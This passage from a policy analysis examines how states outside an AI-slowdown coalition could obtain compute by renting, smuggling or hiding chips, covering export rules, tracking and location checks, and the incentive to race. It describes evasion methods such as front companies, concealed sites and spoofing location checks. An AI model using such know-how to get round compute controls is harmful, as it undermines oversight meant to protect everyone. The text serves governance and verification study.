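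The coalition could meet much of the demand by selling cheap access to models that stay on its own computers. Governments would get the economic benefits but would still depend on a seller that could cut them off, which many of them want to avoid. The coalition could reassure them by letting both powers host the models, or by placing some of the computers in the customers' countries under joint guard. It could also keep publishing models well behind the frontier, which would give a holdout nothing it didn't already have.

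Any such rule would have to come early. Negotiations over chips and inspections could take years, and every open model released in the meantime would improve the holdouts' starting point. Companies that expected a ban might also hurry to publish before it took effect. The two governments could agree to hold back new frontier weights while they negotiated the rest. This temporary halt would need no inspectors, because anyone with an internet connection could see a breach.

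## Could a state rent the computing it lacks?

A state without enough chips could rent them for less than most governments spend on a single large research project. But it would depend on a provider that could see roughly what it was doing with them and cut off its access. Renting would therefore threaten a slowdown mainly where the coalition could not monitor the data centre, or where the host government took it over.

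### What renting costs

A cloud customer uploads code and data over the internet and runs them on the provider's servers. The provider knows whose name is on the contract, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can end the service within minutes. Nobody has that control over a state that owns its chips. But the customer keeps anything it has already downloaded. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and each takes only hours to download, so ending the service after the run has finished doesn't take away the model.

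Performing 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Rental prices vary with demand and contract length. The table assumes $2 to $4 an hour and compares the rent with the 2025 purchase price of about $31,000 per chip.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips and time | Rent | Cost of buying the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 H100s for 29 days | $1.4–2.8 million | $31 million |
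| 10²⁶ | 32,000 H100s for 90 days | $140–280 million | $1 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (the earlier example) | 160,000 H100s for 90 days | $0.7–1.4 billion | $5 billion |

The actual cost would be higher, because a developer also pays for experiments and failed runs, and providers usually want multi-year commitments for very large clusters. Even at five times these prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at most $1.4 billion, which any of the nine candidates could pay. A mid-sized company could afford a run that broke the MIRI ban.

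### What a provider can see

A provider can rule out large training runs by most customers just by counting their chip-hours. Even at full speed in the faster 8-bit format, an H100 needs about 140,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A customer that has used fewer hours can't have trained a model above the MIRI ban's threshold on the provider's chips, whatever software it ran.

For larger customers, the provider can look at electricity use and network traffic. Training a model takes thousands of chips working in sync and exchanging results after each step, so their power use rises and falls together and most of the traffic stays inside the building. When a company serves users, small groups of chips work independently, demand follows the time of day, and short requests and answers flow in and out.

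The provider can't tell from these signs whether the customer is training a language model or a weather model, or how capable the model is. Reinforcement learning makes the work even harder to identify. A customer trying to hide could also add meaningless traffic, or split its work among several providers, none of which would see the total unless they pooled their records. Customers who rent whole machines and install their own software reveal even less. For the biggest customers, a provider would probably have to ask for evidence, for example by having an inspector rerun a sample of the work and compare the results.

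### How Chinese companies rented chips they couldn't buy

For years, US export controls governed where a chip went but did little to restrict who used it. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued an opinion that providing computing over a network was not subject to export rules. BIS repeated this in 2014. An Nvidia chip could therefore sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in an AFP report carried by China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

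Chinese companies used this gap on a large scale. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with no models of its own, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. At 2025 prices, that would pay for about 147,000 H100s, nearly enough to complete the example run in 90 days and on the scale that a slowdown would most need to control.

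Intermediaries also make it harder to know who the customer is. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Malaysia responded in November by preparing an advisory for data-centre operators. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios says Moonshot gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right, renting has already helped a developer get close to the frontier, but this is an accusation by a rival government.

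### The rules in force

The US government narrowed this gap in its export controls on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world that uses controlled American chips needs a licence to supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

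The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. A Chinese customer could therefore rent 750 H100s without a licence and perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in under 40 days. It might also rent 750 from each of several unconnected providers, which would suit many separate experiments better than one large training run.

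| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on renting |
|---|---|---|
| BIS remote-access rule | In force since 19 November; existing services have 90 days to get a licence | Licence needed for large Chinese and other embargoed customers |
| BIS rule on chip sales to China | Issued in January 2026 | Chinese recipients must screen remote users |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not yet law | Would give BIS explicit power over remote access |
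| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in the House in June | Would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily |
| Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded; BIS never enforced it | None |

The January rule, published in the Federal Register, applies to chips the United States has agreed to sell to China, and calls for recipients to run "rigorous" checks on their customers' identity. The June bill is weaker because it relies on providers to volunteer information about paying customers. Yet its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, presented it as a way to stop China from renting what it can't buy, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

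The Remote Access Security Act matters because the November rule may lack a secure legal basis. BIS built its powers around the movement of goods, and *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted in August that it was unclear whether the agency could police cloud services at all. The new rule avoids this problem by attaching the condition to the chips, so that the licence covers exporting or transferring hardware for a forbidden use. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about earlier overseas deals "contestable", so a court may have to decide. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the act among legislation to come.

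The market reacted to the rule before any court could act on it. Nanos and colleagues report that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Even earlier, Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity while they still could, according to a Reuters report of 12 November summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Outsiders would have the same reason to sign long contracts while the great powers negotiated a slowdown.

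Chinese companies can still get around the rule in two ways. They may legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. They can also use front companies. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, describes a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to firms that are American on paper but under Chinese control. A provider that checks only the name on the contract would miss these customers.

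For a slowdown, the rule's main weakness is that it barely restricts non-frontier states. None of the nine strongest candidates is under a US arms embargo, so a French, Indian or Emirati company can rent as many chips as it can pay for.

### Renting under a slowdown agreement

Article VI of the MIRI draft would let coalition members sell chips to each other, under monitoring, but not to outsiders. An outsider could still rent chips in a member state. Those chips would be subject to the same inspections as any others, so the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to the renter too. MIRI mentions a stricter version that would bar outsiders from renting chips, or even from using the coalition's models over the internet.

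The looser version has considerable advantages. A government that can rent the computing its hospitals and companies need has less reason to build its own data centre, and the coalition learns something about that government's work. A complete ban would send those customers to any holdout with spare chips, but it would also give undecided states a stronger reason to join.

Even if rentals were monitored, an outsider could use rented chips for permitted work and keep its own for forbidden work. By the earlier estimate, 64 H100s can run about 400 AI agents, so 750 rented ones could run about 4,700. A state with 1,000 H100s that had been using a quarter of them for agents could move those agents to rented chips and use all of its own for experiments. This would give it only a third more computing for experiments, an increase the coalition could probably tolerate for a state with so few chips.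 For a state with 100,000 H100s, it would make more sense to refuse large rentals altogether.

### If the host takes the data centre

The coalition's control over rented chips depends on the provider keeping control of them. That is least certain in the Gulf, where American companies are putting very large clusters in states that could later refuse to join the coalition or leave it.

The Gulf agreements give the American side several kinds of control. G42 is responsible for building the Abu Dhabi campus, but American companies are to run its data centres. Washington's chip approvals for G42 and Humain depend on both companies meeting security and reporting requirements, and the Emirates promised to guard against the diversion of American technology. These terms were mainly meant to stop chips and know-how from reaching China. They offer less protection against a host government that wants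 the hardware for itself, because that government controls the local police and the power supply.

The owner could respond remotely by closing accounts, deleting encryption keys and wiping the software that manages the servers. The chips would probably still work, because Nvidia says it doesn't build kill switches into them. Much of the software needed to train a model is freely available, so competent engineers could reinstall a good part of the system, though it might take weeks or months.

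Keeping a large cluster working is also hard. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. With 100,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, failures would interrupt the run about every half hour. The American operator's staff know how to handle this, but most would presumably leave. G42 has engineers of its own, and a host that planned the seizure could hire more beforehand.

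A shortage of spare parts would take effect too slowly to prevent a single training run. After Western leasing companies cancelled their contracts in 2022, Russia held on to some 400 of their aircraft, and its airlines kept many of them flying with parts from other planes or from third countries. A government that seized a data centre wouldn't need it for nearly as long, since a site like OpenAI's in Abilene, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, could complete the example run in 58 days.

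One training run wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model, since the host would still need good data and methods. The host might gain more by obtaining a finished model. A data centre that serves a frontier model holds a copy of its weights, and a host that obtained a usable copy would reach the paused frontier at once. Companies encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to compute with them, and a host with physical access could spend months before an open break looking for a way to extract them. The November rule also removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, so their protection now depends mainly on the companies and on the conditions attached to chip licences.

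If the Emirates or Saudi Arabia seized the computing sites they host, they would lose their supply of new chips and probably much of their relationship with Washington, so seizure is unlikely in ordinary times. A government that expected to lose both anyway would have less to fear. The safest course for the coalition would be to keep unreleased models out of these sites and limit how many chips each host receives until it joins the coalition. Chips that needed regular permission from abroad to keep working would help more, but today's chips lack that feature.

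### If a participant moves its work abroad

An American or Chinese developer that moved forbidden research to a holdout state might be a more serious danger than a small state's own programme. Megaspeed's purchases suggest that a front company could assemble the hardware. The developer would already have frontier algorithms, experienced staff and its own unreleased models, so it would start at the frontier instead of spending years catching up.

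Such a project would leave evidence at home. The company's accounts would show the rent for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the researchers would have to move abroad or log in from home. An honest government could find this evidence by auditing the few companies capable of the work. If the government were helping the project, its rival would have to rely on intelligence from the host country and on records from banks and chip suppliers.

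The November rule is a useful precedent because it classifies a customer by the location of its headquarters and ultimate parent, regardless of where the data centre is. A slowdown agreement could bind American and Chinese companies in the same way. But the rule favours American companies. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, yet exempts companies with American parents as long as the exporter reports the shipments. China could hardly accept that exemption in a shared agreement. Each country would have to declare the computing its companies own or rent abroad and let the other check it. Chinese data centres in the United States, a loophole under the present controls, would then be among the easiest sites to inspect.

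## Could smuggled or hidden chips be enough?

Smugglers already move enough chips for a small state to break the MIRI ban on large training runs. They would have much more trouble supplying a run at today's frontier, and the site for one would be hard to hide. The bigger problem for a coalition is the millions of chips that companies will have sold before any agreement starts. Nobody has a full list of where they are, and a government that expected a slowdown could set some aside while the great powers were still negotiating.

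### How many chips smugglers move

Most of the evidence concerns China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year.

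Grunewald and Fist couldn't count smuggled chips directly, so they simulated two sources of supply: vendors inside China, and cloud companies elsewhere in Asia that pass on part of what they buy. The vendors probably account for most of the estimate. Wall Street Journal reporters had identified about 70 vendors and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, which gives about 118,000 chips a year. The low ends give 8,000 chips a year, and the high ends give 1.8 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much an average vendor sells, which is the figure with the weakest evidence.

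Online advertisements point to a similar total. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The true number could be lower, because some listings may be fake, or higher, because large buyers probably deal with suppliers privately. In October 2023, the same two researchers had estimated only a 50% chance that a determined smuggling effort would exceed 12,500 chips in 2024. Grunewald later estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing, but that figure doesn't separate the two.

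The court cases involve fewer chips. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million that had gone to Malaysia. A reported order of 2,400 H100s for China cost $120 million. At that price, the Singapore servers would have held about 7,800 chips. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 older A100s had arrived before investigators stopped later shipments. A month later they announced a Texas case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

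In the largest case, in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over servers that a Southeast Asian company had bought for about $2.5 billion. They alleged that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks. At the same price per chip, these four cases together cover a little over 20,000 chips that reached China or may have done so. That is far below the estimate for 2024 alone, so either most smuggling goes unpunished or the estimate is too high.

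Russia is the most relevant case for a non-frontier state. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, despite US sanctions. Russia has far less money and a much smaller technology industry than China, but it obtained three times as many chips as Mistral used to train its Large 3 model.

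### What those chips could train

The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples and treats every chip as an H100.

| Chips | Time to reach the MIRI ban (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time for the example of a dangerous model (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the most MIRI would leave unmonitored | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 2,400, one reported order for China | 12 days | 17 years |
| 9,000, the shipments to Russia | 3 days | 4.4 years |
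| 140,000, the central estimate for China in 2024 | 5 hours | 3.4 months |

A single large order would be enough to break the MIRI ban within two weeks. But to train the dangerous model in a few months, one buyer would need about as many chips as all of China's smugglers delivered in a year, and those smugglers sold to many separate customers. Chinese vendors who advertised servers each had only about 1,200 chips in stock on average.

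If better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold a year, then by the end of 2029 the 9,000 chips in Russia could train the example model in about two months, provided they still worked. A coalition could tolerate smuggling on that scale if it planned to last only a year or two, but not if it planned to last a decade.

### What a secret site needs

Smuggled chips are useful for training only in a building with a lot of electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the power demand of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful cluster in March 2025, at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. Colossus then had about 200,000 chips, so each needed roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 160,000 H100s for the example run would use 240 megawatts. The 9,000 chips in Russia would use about 14 megawatts, and 1,000 chips would use 1.5 megawatts,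 no more than a large hospital.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. A 240-megawatt site needs its own substation and heavy cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and its waste heat shows up in infrared images. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo described a possible way around this. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of a Chinese breach, the government hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, where a large power supply and construction work look normal. Few smaller countries have both a suitable dam and enough smuggled chips to make this worthwhile. But a site with 1,000 chips could fit into an ordinary factory or university.

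The buyer also needs fast switches and cables to make thousands of chips work as one machine. Few suppliers make these, so a coalition could watch orders for them too. Chips from many vendors would probably include several models, and in a synchronised run the faster ones would often have to wait for the slower ones. At the failure rate Meta experienced, a run on 9,000 chips would be interrupted every five or six hours. The manufacturer wouldn't honour a warranty, so the site would need its own spares.

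A large secret site would also need electricians, network engineers and people who had trained large models. If a country's few experienced researchers stopped publishing or left their jobs at the same time, foreign intelligence services would probably notice. Smaller projects need fewer people and are easier to hide, but they take much longer to produce anything dangerous.

### Would smuggling survive a slowdown?

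Smuggling chips is unusually easy today. Smugglers buy from an open world market, in which Nvidia's partners sell chips through several layers of distributors. Reports from 2024 suggest that Chinese buyers paid little more than the American price and waited only weeks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security spent $55 million on enforcement that year, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that three reported smuggling operations earned more than twice that amount. The bureau had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

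A slowdown that included China would close much of this market. The coalition could record new chips where they are made and packaged, mostly in Taiwan, and track each one to a monitored site. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the AI Futures Project's plan, which would require chip factories and buyers to register and accept inspections, and owners to get permission before reselling. A missing shipment would then prompt an investigation within days, whereas exposing a front company can now take years.

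China's role in chip smuggling would change the most under a slowdown. At present, Chinese law and an agreement between the American and Chinese governments reportedly prevent American investigators from working in China, and Chinese buyers rarely face penalties. Under a slowdown, Chinese police would be looking for smuggled chips too, and China would stop being a convenient source for buyers in other countries. According to customs data analysed by Nikkei Asia, American chips worth over $570 million went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million the year before. Most of these were ordinary chips, but the same traders could handle AI chips.

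Smugglers would still have some advantages. A holdout government that could no longer buy chips legally would pay far more than today's small premium. Old servers would be the obvious source. If owners retired a fifth of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents each year, about 3.4 million would leave service, and a holdout would need only one in 380 of these to match the shipments to Russia. If a coalition carefully counted new chips but let companies sell old ones for scrap, smugglers would have a large supply, so inspectors would also have to watch old chips being destroyed.

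Chips for home computers are a poor substitute for data-center chips. Astral Codex Ten argues that hundreds of small chips can't economically replace one H100, because they have too little memory and lose too much time exchanging data. This is a reason for a coalition to leave consumer hardware alone for now, although the argument will weaken as home computers improve.

### Finding the chips already sold

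Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. No single method would be enough, but they fail in different circumstances, so a hidden site would have to evade all of them.

Sales records are the best place to start tracing chips. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing presumably know where nearly all of their chips are. Records get worse further down the supply chain. Nvidia usually sells to server makers, which sell to customers directly or through resellers, and Grunewald and Fist conclude that American chip companies often don't know where their products end up. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so it gains little by asking more questions than the law requires. Even accurate records can mislead.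 Nvidia attributed about 18 per cent of its 2024 revenue to Singapore based on where it billed customers, but most of the chips went elsewhere.

Inspectors can check the records by counting chips and reading serial numbers. This is very reliable inside a declared site, as long as inspectors make repeat visits. The 2,400 H100s in the order for China spent some weeks in a Malaysian data centre before moving on, and a visit during those weeks would have found them at their recorded location. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that companies' own reports don't replace outside oversight, and neither do governments'. Surprise inspections could extend to undeclared buildings in member states, but someone would first have to suspect the right building. A holdout could refuse both kinds of inspection.

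Electricity use is more helpful for finding large sites than small ones. A grid operator would almost certainly notice a new customer drawing 240 megawatts, though it may not know whether the customer is training AI or mining bitcoin. A holdout government could build its own power plant or order the operator to keep quiet, and the coalition would then have to rely on satellite images. Electricity data would be little help in finding a 1.5-megawatt site, because too many ordinary buildings use a similar amount of power.

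Informants can expose a site of any size. The UN board lists whistleblower protection among its verification methods, because employees can confirm or contradict what a company says. Grunewald and Fist want the United States to pay people who report chip smuggling, as its financial regulator already does for securities fraud. The securities programme has received tips from at least 130 countries and has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. But nobody can predict when an informant will come forward, and someone who exposes a secret government project risks prison or worse. A lack of reports from an authoritarian state is therefore only weak evidence that it has no hidden site.

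Location checks would show roughly where a chip is without anyone having to visit it. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. This can show that a chip is probably still in Malaysia and not in northern China, without revealing which building it is in. Grunewald and Fist think chip designers could add the feature through software, so it could cover many chips already in use.

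The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine nearer the trusted computer could then answer in the chip's place. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, since a bad connection could also cause it. An owner who wants to hide a chip can disconnect it, so the coalition would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to send an inspector. Location checks would therefore work well with customers who want to keep buying chips, but badly with a state that has already lost its supply.

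Grunewald and Fist also propose that owners should give the US government the serial numbers whenever they move or sell more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months. That threshold would suit an export control aimed at large buyers. A coalition enforcing the MIRI limits would need a lower threshold, because 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten months.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking individual chips to searching for secret data centres. They doubt that a coalition could reliably detect secret sites, and better methods of distributed training will let many small data centres act as one large one, so there may be no conspicuous building to find. Chips are also more closely tied to the activity an agreement restricts, whereas a building with a large power supply could be used for anything.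 Finally, a coalition that knows how many chips left the factory and how many it has seen can work out how many are missing, but it has no similar way to calculate how many secret data centres it has failed to find.

A coalition could not tell from this sum where the missing chips are. Some will have broken, and others may be in warehouses. The coalition would still have to search for sites, but it could use the number of missing chips to estimate how large a site might be.

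### The share that would stay hidden

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on nearly all chips being countable. It would control the supply of new chips, locate those already sold and move them to audited sites, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), this would track 98.5 per cent of chips. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99 per cent of computing useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, though he called the estimate of the remaining 1 per cent "a bit uncertain". No government has tried to count the world's chips in this way, so 98.5 per cent is an assumption about what a competent effort could achieve.

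The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would be about 257,000 chips, which could complete the example run in 56 days if one developer had them all. In the group's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5 per cent of those would be three million. To leave no more than 160,000 chips untracked, the number used in the example, a coalition would have to track 99.1 per cent of today's stock and 99.92 per cent of the stock in 2029.

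Kokotajlo argues that a secret project with a tiny share of the world's computing power couldn't keep up with the open projects. He adds that anyone who thinks such a project could reach superintelligence within two years should expect the open projects, with far more chips, to get there in months. This is a good argument under his plan, in which the open projects keep advancing for most of the period. It is weaker under a complete pause, because the frontier stands still and the number of chips the secret project has matters more than its share of the total.

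The missing chips would also have to be under one actor's control. The 1 per cent outside large data centres belongs to start-ups, universities and other small owners around the world. If it is distributed across countries like the rest, only about 31,000 H100-equivalents of today's stock are outside the United States and China, divided among some 190 countries. A government could seize those on its own territory, but few governments would gain more than a few thousand.

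Deliberate hiding would produce a more dangerous concentration of chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could collect between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the diversion.

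No smaller state could hide nearly as many chips. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing, so even the top of that range would mean diverting around a seventh of its own. A state with 1 per cent of today's total that diverted the same share would have about 24,000 H100-equivalents and need 20 months for the example run. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant expects secret American or Chinese projects to have more chips and more knowledge than any outsider. The chips most likely to escape a count would therefore belong to the countries taking part in the slowdown.

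A holdout has less need than a signatory to hide its chips, because it never promised to declare them. The coalition would also know from sales records roughly how many it had bought legally. Hidden chips would matter mainly if they made the holdout's stock much larger than the coalition believed, or if a state signed the agreement so that it could keep buying chips and hide some.

Smuggling also makes it harder for governments that intend to comply to prove that they are complying. Kokotajlo worries that China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, and so couldn't prove to the United States that it wasn't hiding them. Malaysia could have the same problem with chips that passed through its data centres on the way elsewhere. The coalition would have to decide whether to accept an honest but incomplete count, and a suspicious member could cite the missing chips as evidence of cheating.

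The easiest way to reduce that gap is to begin registering new chips before there is an agreement. The United States could start the register alone, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. If world AI computing keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before registration began would provide about 38 per cent of it after one year, 15 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three, even if none wore out. A holdout would still have plenty of computing power if it obtained even a few per cent of those older chips, which total 17 million H100-equivalents, but inspectors could concentrate on tracing them.

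## When would a state gain by staying outside?

A state that could get enough chips to race might still do better by joining the slowdown. Its government would weigh its chance of building something valuable against the cost of trying and the benefits it would give up by staying out. Most countries can't realistically race, so a refusal to sign by Paraguay would be much weaker evidence of a plan to race than a refusal by South Korea.

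### Outsiders that wait, sell or race

A country with no large data centres and no AI developers would not threaten the slowdown by staying outside, because it would not advance the frontier whether or not it signed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that the coalition would still have to pay to keep checking that this had not changed. Early on, few members would share that cost, and small countries might put off joining because their share would be large for their economies. The team therefore expects the founders to do much of the early monitoring.

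Other states could earn money by staying outside the limits. They might host a foreign developer's forbidden work, or let their own companies skip safety checks and sell AI services more cheaply. At the rental prices given earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would bring in $140–280 million, mostly for the owner of the chips. If the host state kept a tenth, it would get $14–28 million, which would matter to a country with a $10 billion economy but hardly to the Emirates. The coalition could outbid most developers looking for a host, but paying one state to refuse them would encourage others to threaten to host. MIRI's team expects companies that face competition from cheap foreign AI services to lobby their own governments against joining the coalition.

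A few states might race, meaning that they would try to reach or pass the paused frontier themselves.

### The racer's choice

A state gains more by racing than by joining if

p(1 − s)V − c − k > b

Here p is the chance that the state's programme would reach a valuable capability if nobody interfered, and s is the chance that the coalition stops it first. V is the value of success to the state, minus the catastrophe risk that the state itself bears. The cost of the programme is c, the loss from the coalition's penalties is k, and the value of membership is b. The units are arbitrary. In the two cases below, V is 100, c is 1, k is 2 and b is 1, so the states differ only in p and s.

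| | Weaker state | Stronger state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, p | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Chance of being stopped, s | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain, p(1 − s)V | 2.5 | 16 |
| Gain after costs and penalties | −0.5 | 13 |
| Benefit of joining, b | 1 | 1 |
| Better choice | Join | Stay out and race |

The stronger state expects to gain so much that modest penalties and rewards barely affect its decision. To make it join by those means alone, the coalition would have to raise k and b together from 3 to more than 15. Alternatively, it could raise the chance of stopping the programme from 20 per cent to above 80, or cut the programme's chance of success from 20 per cent to below 5. Chip controls help with both, because a state with fewer chips is less likely to succeed and needs more time, which gives the coalition longer to find and stop the programme. The weaker state is much closer to changing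 its mind, and would race if its chance of success rose above 8 per cent.

Membership may be worth nothing to some governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats whether states would accept the monitoring that an agreement needs as a key question. If a government disliked inspections more than it valued the benefits, b would be negative. At b = −1, the weaker state would do better by racing than by joining, but if the coalition punished only racers, the state would do best by staying out without racing.

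A state might also stay out in order to wait. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have technical capacity and close ties to both great powers. Delaying lets them keep access to both sides' technology and markets, whereas committing early could leave them stuck with the losing side's systems or rules. The formula leaves out this value of waiting, which would be highest while governments doubted that the slowdown would last. Waiting is harmless if a state has no data centres, but a state that bought chips while it waited would raise its own chance of success.

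### A small state's share of the harm

The value of success, V, includes the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a successful project is worth 120 to a state if it causes no catastrophe and −80 if it does, and the chance of catastrophe is h. Then V = 120(1 − h) − 80h. At h = 0.1, V is 100, as in the example.

If the state makes up 1 per cent of the world and everyone suffers equally, the same catastrophe would cost the world 8,000. The state's expected loss is 8, but the world's is 800. The stronger state would keep racing unless it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than 47 per cent. If everyone's losses are counted, success would be worth the risk only if that risk were below 1.5 per cent.

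Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That would be right if governments put enough weight on their countries' survival and believed the risk was high enough. If the stronger state's government valued its country's survival at 8,000 instead of 80, it would stop racing once it believed the risk was above about 1 per cent. Governments will disagree about the risk, and the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to race. A government that expected someone else to build the system anyway would also see little safety in holding back, so a slowdown that looks fragile gives outsiders more reason to break it.

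Companies may have even less reason than governments to be careful. MIRI's team notes that a company outside the coalition would keep the profits if it succeeded but wouldn't pay for the damage if its system escaped control. The company could lobby its government to stay out even if the country as a whole would be better off inside.

### Why free riding keeps treaties small

A slowdown would protect both members and outsiders from dangerous AI, so each country would prefer that the others make the sacrifices. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem in environmental treaties since the 1990s. Because no world government can force a state to stay in a treaty, Barrett looks for self-enforcing treaties, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

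A simple version of the theory has 100 identical countries. Each can cut its pollution at a cost of 3.5 to itself, and each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. If all 100 made the cut, each would gain 96.5 overall. But a country acting alone would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1, so none does.

A treaty can work with four members, because each gives up 3.5 and gets a benefit of 4. If one left, the other three would each be giving up 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would stop, and the country that left would be worse off. With five members, a country that left would save 3.5 and lose only 1, because the other four would continue. The treaty therefore settles at four members, who each have a net gain of 0.5, while the 96 outsiders each gain 4 without doing anything.

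A higher cost makes the treaty larger but less useful. At a cost of 89.5 per country, 90 countries would join, but each member would gain only 0.5. Even if every country cooperated, each would gain only 10.5. Barrett concluded that many countries join self-enforcing treaties mainly when cooperation would bring little benefit.

This result applies only partly to a slowdown, because countries have different amounts to give up. The United States and China have about 82 per cent of the world's AI computing, so a treaty between the two would cover most of it. The many countries with no AI programme would give up little by joining, and would pose little risk to the slowdown if they stayed out. Free riding matters most among the states in between, such as France and South Korea, which would have to hold back their own developers.

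### What changed with the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided the trap. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and Barrett gives much of the credit to its trade measures. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals, or certain products containing them, with countries outside the treaty, so outsiders lost more markets as more countries joined.

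Suppose the treaty among the same 100 countries bans trade between members and outsiders, and each country loses 0.1 for every trading partner on the other side. When few countries have joined, a country that joins loses most of its trade. Once more than 62 others are in, a country loses more by staying out than by cutting pollution, so every remaining country gains by joining.

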